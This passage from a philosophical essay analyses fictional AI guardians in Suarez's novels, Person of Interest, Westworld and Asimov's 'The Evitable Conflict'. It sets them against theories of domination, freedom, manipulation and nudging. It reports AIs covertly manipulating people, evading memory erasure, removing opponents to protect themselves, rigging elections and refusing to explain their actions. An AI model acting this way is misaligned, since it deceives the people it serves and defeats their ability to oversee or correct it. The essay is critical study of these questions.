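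But Sobol's death also makes the weapon worse, because the Daemon can't change its mind or hear an argument as a living tyrant could, and nobody can tell Sobol that one of his assumptions was wrong. Natalie Phillips, the cryptographer who leads the government's investigation, says that the Daemon is "answerable to no one and has no fear of punishment". Suarez told Time that he opposes all "unanswerable concentrations of power", whether in government, business or religion, and by that standard the Daemon of the first novel is close to the worst kind of power.

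Sobol offers a different defence in one of his recordings. He says the Daemon is neither good nor evil and, like fire, will burn anyone who doesn't learn to use it. The comparison understates his responsibility, because he designed the Daemon to target two specific programmers. He is more honest at the end of *Freedom™*, where he says in a last recording that he "resolved to do something terrible" because he saw no other way to make people change.

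Responsibility also spreads as the network grows. Many of the Daemon's human operatives could refuse its orders, though some would risk their lives by doing so. In the second novel, members increasingly issue tasks themselves. Suarez told Rieger that by the time the Daemon had millions of followers, it was no longer what Sobol had envisioned.

### What changes in *Freedom™*

In the first novel, the authorities know that Sebeck is innocent but go ahead with his execution to keep up the story that the Daemon was a hoax. The Daemon fakes his death, then sends him on a quest to show that humanity deserves its freedom. Readers learn most about the new society in *Freedom™* as he crosses America on that quest with an operative named Laney Price.

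He finds self-sufficient communities called holons. One, on tribal land in New Mexico, is building a plant to supply power and fresh water. Another is the farming town of Greeley, Iowa, where workshops use plans from the network to make parts and a nearby farmer rotates cattle and chickens through natural prairie grass. The workshops in the first novel turned cars and motorcycles into weapons.

The Daemon's enemies change as well. A mercenary commander known only as the Major leads private armies into the Midwest, with orders to kill everyone in the network's towns and burn every building. His employers plan to let the Daemon destroy most of the world's companies, protect their own, and take control in the chaos. The plan fails because Sobol had planted a false weakness in the Daemon for them to find. The Daemon broadcasts their plot and wipes out their fortunes, so they can't pay their soldiers.

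| Kind | Cue | *Daemon* | *Freedom™* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Killing | Two programmers, police and agents at the mansion, spammers across the world | Financial executives at the start, mercenaries and civilians later |
| Conduct | Coercion | Companies must obey or lose their data; recruits face threats | The hold on companies continues, but many new members join willingly |
| Conduct | What the network builds | Armed driverless vehicles | Farms, workshops, power and water supplies |
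| Conduct | Members' say | Sobol's prepared tasks come first | Members set tasks, rate one another and can strip a member of power |
| Conduct | The enemies' behaviour | Investigators, several of them decent, alongside the Major | Private armies massacring civilians |
| Telling | Viewpoint | Investigators and early recruits, including Loki | Sebeck among the new communities, plus the network's opponents |
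| Telling | Disclosure of the purpose | Attacks first, hints of a plan later | The plan, and Sobol's regret |

Viewpoint affects the reader's sympathy less here than the table might suggest, because closeness to a character helps only if the reader can tolerate what the character is doing. Suarez also takes readers into the meetings of the people trying to destroy the Daemon, and even writes from the viewpoint of a mercenary who once served Ceaușescu's regime in Romania, but neither makes their cause attractive.

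The enemies are also hard to classify. Their massacres count as a conduct cue because they are events, but they are not evidence of how the Daemon itself behaves. They give the reader something worse to compare it with. Suarez told Time that he wanted readers to begin with a "horrible, scary villain" and then notice that other villains were "running us off a cliff". He also asked whether that would make the Daemon good or merely neutral, and left the question open.

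The Daemon also has few decent opponents left by the end of *Freedom™*. The head of the National Security Agency, who wanted to limit casualties, goes to prison on invented charges. Phillips loses her job, tries to destroy the Daemon so that nobody can take control of it, and ends the book in love with one of its members. The network's supporters would have found a judge with a warrant and a sensible objection much harder to answer than the Major.

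### Loki and the votes

Loki, who becomes the most powerful operative in the network, is a dreadful man. When Suarez introduces him in the first novel, he is setting up the rape of a teenage girl so that he can sell the video. In the second, he sends an army of machines against Sky Ranch, the Major's headquarters, then attacks everyone there, including civilians.

Members watching the assault mark Loki's reputation down heavily. Then a figure called the Burning Man appears to him. It is a likeness of Roy Merritt, an FBI agent who fought the Daemon bravely and whom the Major murdered, and members have made it the guardian of their rules. It asks Loki to stop. When he refuses, it cuts him to level 10, from 56 or 60 (summaries differ). According to TV Tropes, the figure has to give up as many levels as it takes away, and members refill its store by donating their own. Bringing Loki down therefore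 takes a large crowd rather than one angry operative, and the crowd does it almost at once.

Suarez described a system that judges its success by the upvotes and downvotes of millions of members. This is a real check on power, and Rehoboam has nothing like it. *From Parasite to Symbiont* says that Suarez's communities have no votes, no appeals and no room for deliberation, which is hard to reconcile with his description. The article is more convincing about appeals, because the power to rate others does not give a member a hearing. It cites a character who hoards communal goods and is locked out of every service.

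The check also comes late, because the members stop Loki only after his machines have broken through the defences and killed a lot of people. Only members take part in it. Price tells Sebeck that factions in the network call the general public NPCs, after the non-player characters in the background of a game, and Sebeck finds the term obnoxious. Someone outside the network can lose a job or a credit rating to it without learning that it exists, let alone getting a vote. Loki tells Phillips that the network is "just a reflection of the people in it", which is less reassuring because he is one of those people.

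### How much of the reversal is retelling

Suarez wrote the two books as a single manuscript, which was 1,135 pages long by early 2004. He split it because a self-published book of that length would be so hard to sell. He had planned the shift in the program's favor from the start, but the split meant that early readers of *Daemon* had to wait three years for the half in which he makes a case for it.

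In that half, readers learn more about events they have already read. Kevin Carson, a political theorist whose 2010 review P2P Foundation also reprints, says that readers naturally take Sobol at first for a sociopath, a sort of James Bond villain. Later the sabotage turns out to have been a distraction to protect the network while it grew. The facts of the two programmers' murders have not changed. If readers think better of those murders after *Freedom™*, the reason must be what they have since learned about Sobol's purpose and how his enemies compare with him.

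Sobol justifies the Daemon with a forecast. In the first novel he says that tens of millions will die if it succeeds and billions if it fails. As an invented example within those ranges, suppose that 50 million people would die with the Daemon and 2 billion in a collapse that it would certainly prevent. Expected deaths are then lower with the Daemon as long as the chance of collapse without it is above 50 million divided by 2 billion, or 2.5 per cent. The argument looks strong because the forecast needs only a small chance of being right, but readers should be suspicious of it, since a large enough imagined disaster would justify almost anything. Even on these terms, Sobol would have to show that each killing was necessary to prevent the collapse, and it is hard to see how the murder of spammers was.

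In the second novel, fuel prices and unemployment soar as the American economy falls apart. This seems to confirm Sobol's forecast, but the Daemon has been attacking that economy for some time, and TV Tropes partly attributes the worldwide chaos to Sobol's own plan. As with Caleb's file in *Westworld*, the forecast helps cause the events that support it. Real events may also have made the forecast more convincing to readers. Suarez told Time that bank collapses had seemed outlandish when he planned the sequel but had happened by the time he finished it. Readers in January 2010 may have been more willing than usual to forgive an attack on hedge fund managers.

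The rest of the reversal comes from changed behaviour. People who eat from the network's farms and vote down its worst member have reasons to approve of it that nobody had in the first novel, and those reasons don't depend on the order of the chapters. But the killing continues. *Freedom™* opens with a purge of financiers in which robot motorcycles hack a billionaire to death in his safe room.

The first verdict is mainly about how Sobol seized power and the second is mainly about what his followers did with it, so a reader can consistently hold both, as people do about countries that began in conquest and later became decent places to live. The new verdict on the network probably comes mostly from changed behaviour. Any new verdict on Sobol's first victims depends on retelling and is weaker.

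### Readers who disagreed

The entry in the scholarly database Machine Vision UiB matches the plan that Suarez described. According to the entry, the first book portrays the AI as dangerous and violent, while in the second the AI helps its recruits create a more just society, "connected by the protective AI".

Ray Palen, who reviewed the sequel, *Freedom™*, for Bookreporter in January 2011, had nearly the opposite impression. He writes that the network may have begun with good intentions but "has turned dangerously evil", and he calls the novel a horror story for the technological age. Yet he warmly admires the Midwestern communities' return to family, living off the land and love. He thinks these communities are rebelling against the network, but in the plot summaries they belong to it. The publisher's description on Penguin Random House also has Sebeck leading a movement to protect the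 new order, although it calls the Daemon "insidious". Palen seems to approve of what the network builds while crediting it to the other side. His review is poor evidence that the sequel's events support a harsh verdict, but it suggests how strongly a reader can hold to an idea of who the villain is, even after three hundred pages of good deeds.

Carson was delighted with both books, whose new society closely resembles the local, networked economy he recommends to his own readers. He calls the murder of thousands of spammers one of the "more gratifying episodes". TV Tropes judges the Daemon by far the least evil faction, partly on the grounds that it murdered fewer than a dozen people at its inception. Carson, who likes it just as much, counts dozens of dead officers in the siege of the mansion alone, so fans who have come to like a character may undercount its victims.

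Academic readers have mostly been hopeful about the Daemon. Giguère (2013), in *A New Hegemonic Hope*, starts from a passage in the second novel that traces the Daemon's name to the guardian spirits of Greek myth, who watched over people to keep them out of trouble. He connects it with Apuleius, the Roman writer for whom a daemon was a private counsellor to the mind. In his reading, Sobol's program breaks corporate power and motivates people to build something fairer after the market has failed them. He asks whether "motivation" here means guiding people or seducing them into giving up their own judgment. But he treats the question as one the novels dissolve, even though the answer would decide whether the Daemon is a counsellor or a manipulator.

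*From Parasite to Symbiont* begins with Sobol's own comparison of the Daemon to *Sacculina*, a parasite that castrates a crab and takes over its brain. The article argues, mostly with enthusiasm, that the Daemon develops from a parasite into a partner that gives something back. It even lists Merritt among those whose lives improve under the system, although he dies before the second novel starts. Its conclusion is more cautious, warning that the Daemon's kindness depends on absolute compliance and that old hierarchies may survive in less visible forms. In *Vom Dämonischen*, a German review essay that also covers a later Suarez novel, Barberi (2012) describes Suarez's plots as a final battle between machines and humans. That description fits the siege of the mansion better than the defence of Greeley, where people fight on both sides.

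The Bergen database also points readers to an article on the two novels by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, "Brain Imaging and the Epistemology of Vision" (2015). In the novels, the Daemon reads the brain activity of people it interrogates, so lying to it is useless. The Major has to keep Loki alive after stealing his eyes and fingertips because the network's checks include a brain scan. Recruits have no comparable way to inspect the program.

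Palen's review describes a scene in which a man pushes in front of Loki in a shop, and Loki uses the network to bankrupt him, ruin his credit and have a warrant issued over his unpaid parking tickets. This is petty covert steering against someone who can't appeal. Palen thinks the network is evil, but he found the scene funny and wished he had Loki's powers.

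## Philosophical arguments on when covert help is domination

A reader who admires the farms in *Freedom™* may not really disagree with one who objects that nobody can overrule the Daemon. The first is judging how people live under the program, and the second is judging the power it has over them. Political philosophers have argued for decades about which of these determines whether someone is free.

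### The kindly master

Philip Pettit has probably done more than anyone to revive the republican theory of freedom, under which even the slave of a well-meaning master is unfree. In *Just freedom*, an interview in Prospect, he says more generally that nobody who lives under another person's thumb is free, even if that person is "really nice".

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, starts his account of domination with single choices. One agent interferes in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Misrepresenting an option includes deceiving or manipulating someone about it. An agent that can do any of this more or less at will dominates the choice. For example, an employer who could sack a worker for talking about politics dominates that choice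 even if she is allowed to say what she likes at election time, because she speaks only with the employer's permission.

Power over a person's trivial choices gives them only a small complaint. The complaint becomes serious, and the power amounts to domination of the person, when it extends to what Pettit calls the basic liberties, the choices people need for a decent life in their society. His examples include moving house, making contracts and managing one's own affairs. The law and social norms protect these liberties well enough if people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A system that controls nearly all the job offers a man will ever get clearly has power over a basic liberty.

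A person can be dominated without knowing it. If she learns years later that someone else had this sort of power over her, she learns that she was less free than she thought. The dominator, however, must know that it has the means to interfere, because otherwise it can't use them. Rehoboam and its owners easily meet this condition.

The Daemon is a harder case. Pettit separates agents that work out a plan for whatever comes up from agents that only pick from a stock of ready-made plans. A local council that deals with dangers as they arise is the first kind, and the lifeguards it hires, who have one drill for cramp and another for a rip current, are the second. In earlier work he assumed that a team like the lifeguards had no will of its own, but he now sets that assumption aside and allows that they would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who may swim. The Daemon resembles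 the lifeguards because it has prepared responses to news reports. But Pettit's examples are groups of people, and it is doubtful whether a program that matches headlines against a list knows anything about its own power. If it doesn't, the operatives who carry out its orders must be the ones who dominate, since Sobol is dead.

Domination does not require ill will. A guardian that keeps a man off night shifts to save his life is caring for him, but it also dominates him if nobody can check it. The same act can be both because care depends on the guardian's purpose, while domination depends on the controls on the guardian.

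Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book Pettit is answering, thinks republicans have misunderstood their own examples. In his view, slavery and caste are wrong mainly because they make some people the inferiors of others. As Pettit explains it, such subordination exists only between individual people in a real relationship, and only if the weaker party is aware of it. A hidden guardian would therefore dominate people without subordinating them, since nobody can be the inferior of a machine they have never heard of. Any objection to how Rehoboam treats Caleb in the years before he learns of it must be about something other than rank, so Pettit's account fits hidden guardians better than Kolodny's.

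### How likely is the interference?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a liberal view that other people make someone unfree by making actions impossible for her. Republicans accused liberals of counting only the interference that actually happens. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, reply that liberals do count possible interference, but in proportion to how likely it would be if the person tried to act.

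They also count combinations of actions. Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, notes that he is probably free to shoot a policeman on Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, but not on all three days, because he would be in jail after the first. On his account, this is how threats reduce freedom. In an example with invented figures, a woman can take a job, publish criticism of the system that allots jobs, or do both. If critics have a 90 per cent chance of losing their jobs, doing both counts for only 0.1, and her total is 2.1 instead of 3. If a gentler system cuts that chance to 1 per cent, her total is 2.99. On Carter's measure she is now almost as free as if the system didn't exist. For Pettit she is still dominated, because the system can go back to punishing critics at any time.

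A slave with a kindly master would be virtually free only if the master were extremely unlikely to interfere, whatever the slave did, and extremely unlikely to sell him or to die without arranging to free him. The master would also have to keep him as a slave anyway, for some reason of his own. Carter and Shnayderman call this scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic". Real slaves with gentle masters are less free than other people because their good treatment may not last. Kramer adds that anyone who wants oppression to be unlikely will usually try to stop people from accumulating the power to oppress, so in practice liberals and republicans recommend much the same things.

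But a storyteller can create the unrealistic master. A machine doesn't have to grow old or run into debt, and its author can stipulate that it will never harm anyone. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, points out that the liberal and republican definitions might agree about real cases either because they pick out the same thing or because they pick out different things that happen to go together. The definitions disagree about a perfectly reliable guardian, and people who would still hate to live under one are siding with Pettit's republican definition.

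However, only readers have the author's assurance that the machine is reliable. The people in the story can't estimate how often a power interferes if they don't know it exists. So the liberal's reassuring answer would depend on a probability that nobody subject to the machine could check.

The liberals also object that a theory based on the mere possibility of interference makes everyone unfree. Carter and Shnayderman imagine a man named Mark, whose wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife while he naps, though she has no intention of doing so. Their main target is a theory by Christian List and Laura Valentini that counts every possible constraint. Pettit can answer the knife case, because Mark's wife couldn't stab him with impunity. That answer works less well against a larger version of the objection, in which some group might one day seize the state and do as it pleased with everyone.

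Pettit answers by separating two kinds of possibility. It is possible *for* the master to interfere today, because he exists and has the means. It is only possible *that* a junta will form, and until it does there is no agent with power over anyone. Nor do strangers dominate you if they would happily gang up on you but don't know that about each other. The hostile customers in a racist café dominate you only if each of them knows that the others would back him when he tells you to get out.

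This seems right about juntas, but it has an odd consequence for machines that haven't misbehaved yet. If ARIIA could already take over phones and traffic lights at will in the opening scene, and knew that it could, then it was dominating people even while it was only giving sensible advice. Few viewers probably feel that. Either they are missing something about the scene, or using the power matters more than Pettit allows.

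Most fictional guardians use their power, so the argument about idle masters has limited application to them. Jonah Goldwater argues that even the standard examples of unfreedom without interference involve some interference. Under Carter's account, the verdict on a guardian that acts depends on its methods.

False beliefs about one's options don't reduce freedom in Carter's sense, although they may well keep a person from acting. Carter imagines a woman in a room whose door is unlocked, but someone has convinced her that it's locked. She is still free to leave, because she would succeed if she tried. She would be unfree if the door opened only when she typed 200 digits in the right order and nobody had told her the code, because she wouldn't know how to leave.

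Suppose that if the man applied for night work, the system would lower his rating to make employers reject him, and they would. The employers would be acting voluntarily, but Carter still counts the system as a source of the man's unfreedom, because its readiness to lower his rating is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together block him. If the system merely convinces him that there is no night work, he is as free as before. Hiding the advertisement is harder to classify, since he may need it to find out how to apply. A clever enough guardian could therefore control a man's life through his beliefs while barely reducing his freedom. Carter can still say that this wrongs the man, but he must appeal to a value other than freedom to explain why.

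### Hidden influence

Manipulation can cost people money, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that the deeper harm is to autonomy. They start by comparing manipulation with coercion. A man held at gunpoint still makes his own decision. He understands what is happening and why he is handing over his wallet, and some people in his position have refused. People who know that someone is trying to influence them can take that into account and resist or go along. They can't do this with an influence they don't know about, so the resulting decision is partly someone else's.

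One of their examples fits benevolent guardians well. You love martinis but worry about your weight, and you have planned an evening of drinking that you agree is a bad idea. Your friends know this and, without telling you why, post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You stay sober. On their account, this is manipulation, even though the articles are presumably accurate and you are better off by your own standards. In the companion case, your friends openly parade martinis in front of you until you give in, and that isn't manipulation, although you end up worse off. A guardian's covert help can therefore be manipulative even when the outcome is good.

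Cass Sunstein has objected that "hidden" is too vague to define anything. He asks whether a government that prints disgusting pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and his co-authors answer that people can roughly guess why the pictures are there, but that it would be different if the alcohol lobby had paid for them to turn smokers into drinkers. People rely on ordinary assumptions of this kind. A hidden guardian makes one of them false for everyone, namely that they aren't living in something like *The Truman Show*, the 1998 film about a man whose home town is secretly a television studio.

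A more serious limit is that the argument gives only a reason against hidden influence, which other reasons could outweigh. The three authors accept that deceiving a kidnapper to free his victim can be justified, though they still count the manipulation as a harm. A man's life would weigh heavily against that harm. But a kidnapping is over in days, with no time to discuss it with the kidnapper, while the guardian has ten years to talk to the man. I find it hard to see what would excuse its silence after the first few weeks.

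### Nudges and the publicity condition

*Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is the best-known defence of steering people for their own good. A nudge predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their financial incentives. For example, a cafeteria has to put the food in some order, and whatever comes first will sell better. Since no order is neutral and customers can still take whatever they want, Thaler and Sunstein argue that the manager may as well choose an order that leaves customers better off by their own judgment.

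They add a safeguard from John Rawls, the publicity condition, under which a government shouldn't adopt a policy it couldn't or wouldn't defend openly to its citizens. They think subliminal advertising would be unacceptable even if it were announced in advance, because people can't see it working and so can't monitor it.

The condition doesn't require telling each person each time. A tax office can announce that it audits people at random without saying whom it will audit next week. The philosopher Luc Bovens has suggested a stricter condition, that a watchful person should in principle be able to spot each instance. Susser and his co-authors raise a related worry about a letter telling Minnesotans that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes. Even with an accurate figure, the letter could be manipulative if people didn't realise what it was for.

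Serac fails even the weaker version, because he believes that humanity will die out if it learns about his machine. He could cite the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who held that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. Bernard Williams mocked this view as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. But a planner who may keep a policy secret whenever disclosure would do harm gets to decide when anyone may judge him. Part of the harm he fears will also be the anger of people with a legitimate complaint. Before he can cite the riots as a reason for secrecy, he has to show how much of the rioting would be panic rather than protest.

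Suppressing the man's job offers isn't a nudge, because it takes options away. Listing the day jobs first and the night jobs further down the page would be a nudge. That seems fairly harmless if one website does it. If a single system orders every list he sees, the comparison with the cafeteria is weaker, because he can't go elsewhere as a diner can.

### The vulnerable world

The strongest argument for a guardian concerns threats to everyone. In a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly helpful or mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew that in advance. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from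 glass, metal and a battery.

He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, nations can't reliably solve their common problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause devastation even at great cost to themselves. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population or halving global economic output for more than a decade.

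Ordinary policing wouldn't be enough if the weapon were that easy to make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million would use it. That is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion, and a system that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore describes an extreme option in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software scans the feeds for signs of someone building the weapon, and officers check anything suspicious and intervene if necessary. Bostrom argues that if the urn contains such a ball, the usual objections to mass surveillance might not be decisive. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or recommend building such a system now.

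Bostrom's argument is a better defence of surveillance in a desperate situation than many people would like, but a much weaker defence of Rehoboam. Everyone in his example knows about the devices, so the argument supports watching people openly and doesn't directly support secrecy. The officers look for preparations for mass murder, and they don't decide who gets a good job or has children. Bostrom also considers changing people's motives, which is closer to what Serac does to outliers, but he doubts that it would be enough on its own.

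Even the open system faces serious objections. Whoever controls it could use it to rule indefinitely, a danger that Bostrom himself calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designing it to work only when several independent parties agree, a check that Pettit would want too. False alarms are another problem. If the system in the example wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people, it would flag about 8 million of them, or roughly a thousand for every dangerous person. Officers would have to clear nearly all of them correctly, and Serac's facility for outliers illustrates what can happen if they don't.

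The hardest question is who decides that the world is vulnerable enough to justify covert steering, because a forecast as dire as Sobol's can outweigh almost any objection. A public body could at least hear from people who disbelieve the forecast, whereas a hidden guardian decides alone and has an obvious interest in the answer.

### One act under changed conditions

The table starts from a more detailed version of the man's case. The system correctly forecasts that night work would lead to his suicide, so it makes employers refuse him night jobs and offer him day jobs instead. He doesn't know about this and can't stop it, and the system is accountable to nobody. Each row changes one of these facts. The columns apply, in order, the accounts of Pettit; Carter and Kramer; Susser and his co-authors; and Thaler and Sunstein.

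| What changes | Does the system dominate him? | Is he less free to work nights? | Does it manipulate him? | Is it a defensible nudge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consent: he once agreed to secret steering and can't withdraw | Yes | Yes | Less clearly, since he knows it may happen | No, it still removes options |
| Disclosure: it tells him each time | Yes | Yes | No | No, it still removes options |
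| A way out: he knows how to switch it off easily | Hardly, if at all | No | No | Yes |
| Accountability: an independent body can overrule it, but he isn't told | Less, especially if people like him control that body | Yes, unless the body stops the steering | Yes | No |
| Accuracy: the forecast is wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, and it no longer helps him |

Accuracy makes the least difference to whether covert help is domination or manipulation. A wrong forecast makes the system useless or harmful to the man, but pointing out how often Rehoboam is right doesn't answer the charge that it dominates or manipulates people.

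A way out makes the most difference, but only if the man knows about it. If the system had an off switch that nobody had told him about, Carter would presumably treat it like the 200-digit code and say the man still couldn't get night work, because he wouldn't know how. So a writer who gives him a usable way out also has to end at least some of the secrecy. An experimenter who compared that story with the original couldn't tell which change had won readers over. One remedy is a third version in which he learns about the steering but can't stop it.

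Bostrom's argument has no column because the man threatens nobody but himself. If he were planning to release a plague, a way out would defeat the purpose, since people with such plans would be the first to use it. Accurate forecasts would then matter a great deal, because a wrong one would mean using force against an innocent man.

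## Comparison with stories that approve of the guardian

Nine years before *Westworld* introduced Rehoboam, Jonathan Nolan created a secret predicting machine that he wanted audiences to like, for *Person of Interest* (CBS, 2011 to 2016). The A.V. Club's *A new mind behind a familiar face as Westworld hits its stride* (2020) calls Rehoboam's predictive powers "more or less a direct lift" from the earlier show. In its later seasons, Nolan and his fellow producer Greg Plageman introduce a villainous second machine with nearly the same powers as the first. Comparing these two machines is fairer than comparing either with Rehoboam, because the same writers created both for the same audience.

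### The Machine and its limits

Harold Finch, a reclusive programmer, builds the first system, known simply as the Machine, for the American government after the attacks of September 2001. It monitors communications and cameras across the country and predicts who is about to be involved in a killing. The government cares only about terrorism, so Finch hires John Reese, a former CIA operative, to prevent the ordinary murders. Finch also gives the Machine three limits:

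1. It gives his team a person's social security number and nothing else. They have to find out for themselves whether that person is a likely victim or a likely killer.
2. Nobody can look inside it or aim it at a target of their choosing.
3. Finch erases its memory every night, so that it can't develop into a person.

The first two limits are useful because they require someone to investigate before anything happens to the person behind the number, and they stop a jealous official from using the Machine to follow his wife. But the people it watches haven't agreed to any of this, and nobody supervises Finch. The third limit has failed by the end of the second season, when the Machine has secretly arranged to move itself somewhere nobody can interfere with it.

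In *Eagle Eye*, ARIIA starts planning a massacre when it breaks with its superiors. Nolan treats the Machine's escape more like a liberation. In Gizmodo's *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity*, he says Finch created a life, then turned it back into a machine by stopping it from growing. Amy Acker, who plays the hacker Root, was very moved by the scene where Root discovers the nightly erasures.

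When the series began, Nolan told Gizmodo that there were "big questions about whether the machine is good or bad". By the third season, he argued that it had to be benevolent because "it's saving people".

### Samaritan

The rival system, Samaritan, began as a government project that Congress dropped once the Machine was working. Greer, a former British spy, later brings it online. In EFF's *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, the show's creators say Finch built a machine he "supposed was sympathetic to humankind", and ask what would happen if someone built one without that concern. Samaritan's operators can aim it at particular people, and it removes those it predicts will disrupt law and order. TV Tropes' *Season 4, Episode 5* recounts how Samaritan rigs an election and uses an assassination to install a puppet governor, and reveals that it has done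 the same 57 more times around the country.

Samaritan, which Semafor calls "malignant", has more in common with the Machine than that word suggests. Its creator, like the Machine's, repeatedly erased its memories, according to Gizmodo. In io9's *Forget Skynet*, Nolan describes both systems as "manipulating small teams of loyalist humans". Plageman adds that the Machine might be able to crash the stock market or stop crime for a day, as Samaritan does. However, Finch didn't design it for that, and it might decide against it.

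One scene in the fourth-season episode "The Cold War" allows a nearly direct comparison of the two machines. Gizmodo's *The Most Terrible Revelation In Last Night’s Person Of Interest* describes Reese going to deal with a would-be murderer and finding one of Samaritan's agents already reassuring her that her husband has died of an "accidental" insulin overdose. Both machines have made the same prediction about the woman without her knowledge, but Reese came to prevent the killing and Samaritan has carried it out for her. That difference gives viewers a good reason to prefer the Machine here, regardless of the voices or music.

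Samaritan then gives New York a day without crime, on which the police catch large numbers of criminals. This is much harder to object to. The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest* admits that the day could win Samaritan supporters, but concludes that it is "really meant to manipulate and confuse". One of Samaritan's agents partly confirms this in a line quoted in Person of Interest Wiki's *The Cold War*, where he tells Root that Samaritan wanted to show the Machine what the city looked like under its control. But the review's conclusion is a judgment about Samaritan's purpose. If the Machine had arranged the same arrests, many viewers would probably have been delighted.

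After the quiet day, Samaritan causes chaos by making private information public. Five years later, in *Westworld*, Nolan and Lisa Joy had Dolores do something similar, though she sends people only their own files. She is on the side the audience supports. Violence follows both acts, so an audience can't use the violence alone to decide whom to blame.

### How the two machines use people

In the third season, the Machine makes its most troubling request when it tells the team to kill a congressman. They refuse. Doux Reviews (2014) recounts Root's later complaint that the congressman's death would have prevented everything that followed, including the deaths of dozens of innocent people, and credits the writers with leaving the question open. Finch later cites the request as a reason to distrust any such machine. His colleague Shaw, a former government assassin, reminds him that she used to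 kill many people at the Machine's direction and that he built it for that purpose.

The Machine, the guardian that *Person of Interest* approves of, also has people killed, but its agents can refuse. In its debate with Samaritan, it concedes that it can't win and is still prepared to lose its human agents, but it knows they are willing to die for the cause.

Their consent is incomplete. In a speech that the Person of Interest Wiki reproduces, Root tells Finch that seven people must now live under identities that she and the Machine have created, or Samaritan will find and kill them. "You're not a free man anymore, Harold," she says, and he seems to have had little say in it. Lionel Fusco, a police detective whom Reese originally blackmailed into helping, spends most of the series not knowing that the Machine exists. Asked whether Fusco would ever learn the truth, Nolan told io9 that he wasn't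 sure Fusco would "be able to wrap his brain around it". Ignorance does protect Fusco, who isn't on Samaritan's list of targets. The Machine also starts using a con artist, Harper Rose, who, like Rehoboam's bounty hunters, isn't told whom she is working for.

Finch finally releases a virus that will destroy both Samaritan and the Machine. Samaritan warns him that he will kill his own creation. TV Tropes' *Season 5, Episode 12* quotes his reply that humanity will endure with or without the Machine and that "the same cannot be said about a world under your control". The Machine shows him a forecast of how the world and his friends would have fared without it, and then stops working. Some time later it restores itself from a satellite and contacts Shaw, so the hopeful ending is the return of a secret surveillance system that nobody voted for.

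Viewers are much better prepared to accept this from the Machine than from Rehoboam. Every episode opens with the warning "You are being watched", as Smithsonian magazine's *How TV’s “Person of Interest” Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society* points out, so viewers know about the surveillance from the start instead of learning of it from a victim's file. The Machine's identity then "slowly forms in the background", in the words of TV Obsessive, while viewers get to know the people it helps. Samaritan talks to Root through a small boy who says "I will destroy you", which The A.V. Club's reviewer found terrifying. The next episode, "If-Then-Else", follows the Machine's reasoning as it tests one plan after another for getting its team through a mission.

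### Asimov's Machines

In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), nobody destroys the guardian and only one person is horrified by it. By 2052, four giant computers called the Machines plan the world economy, each handling one region. Everyone knows about them and takes their advice, because war, famine and unemployment have ended. Then small things start to go wrong. A steel company produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and a few thousand workers in Tientsin lose their jobs. In the food industry of the East, waste has risen from about 0.001 per cent to just under 0.1 per cent.

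Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent taking orders from the Machines. He thinks its members are ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit them, and he wants to outlaw the group. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, thinks he has it backwards:

1. Whenever a manager departs from a Machine's advice, the departure becomes part of its data.
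2. The Machine can therefore predict how far he will depart next time, and change its advice so that he ends up doing the right thing anyway.
3. So disobedience by the Society's members can't explain the errors.
4. Every robot must obey a law against harming a human being, and the Machines have extended it to humanity as a whole.
5. Losing the Machines would harm humanity, so they protect themselves by easing their enemies out of important positions.

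The second step is a very pure form of covert steering. If the best output is 90 tonnes and a manager always produces a tenth less than the Machine recommends, the Machine recommends 100. The manager then produces 90 tonnes, believing that he has defied it.

The people the Machine moves aside suffer only a little, at least as others tell it. The manager of an iodine plant loses his business when a better plant opens in the same city, because the Machine allowed the competitor and didn't warn him. He becomes an engineer at the new plant, with less pay and responsibility. Francisco Villafranca, the canal's engineer, resigns after he is blamed for a cave-in. He insists that the Machine gave him a different answer the first time. His superiors assume he is covering up his own mistake, but if Calvin is right, he was probably telling the truth.

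Nobody died in the cave-in, but somebody easily could have, and Villafranca lost his job and his reputation. Readers hear about him only from a cheerful official who can't find the paperwork. If a few pages showed Villafranca trying to convince people that the computer had changed its answer, they would read a lot like Caleb's story.

When Byerley's staff ask the Machine to account for its errors, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin thinks it is refusing to explain because the truth would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy. She adds that the Machines may be leading humanity towards farming, a caste system or anarchy, and that they should not say so because people would resist. Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war always decided it.

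"How horrible!" he says.

"Perhaps how wonderful!" she replies. All conflicts can now be avoided, and "Only the Machines, from now on, are inevitable!"

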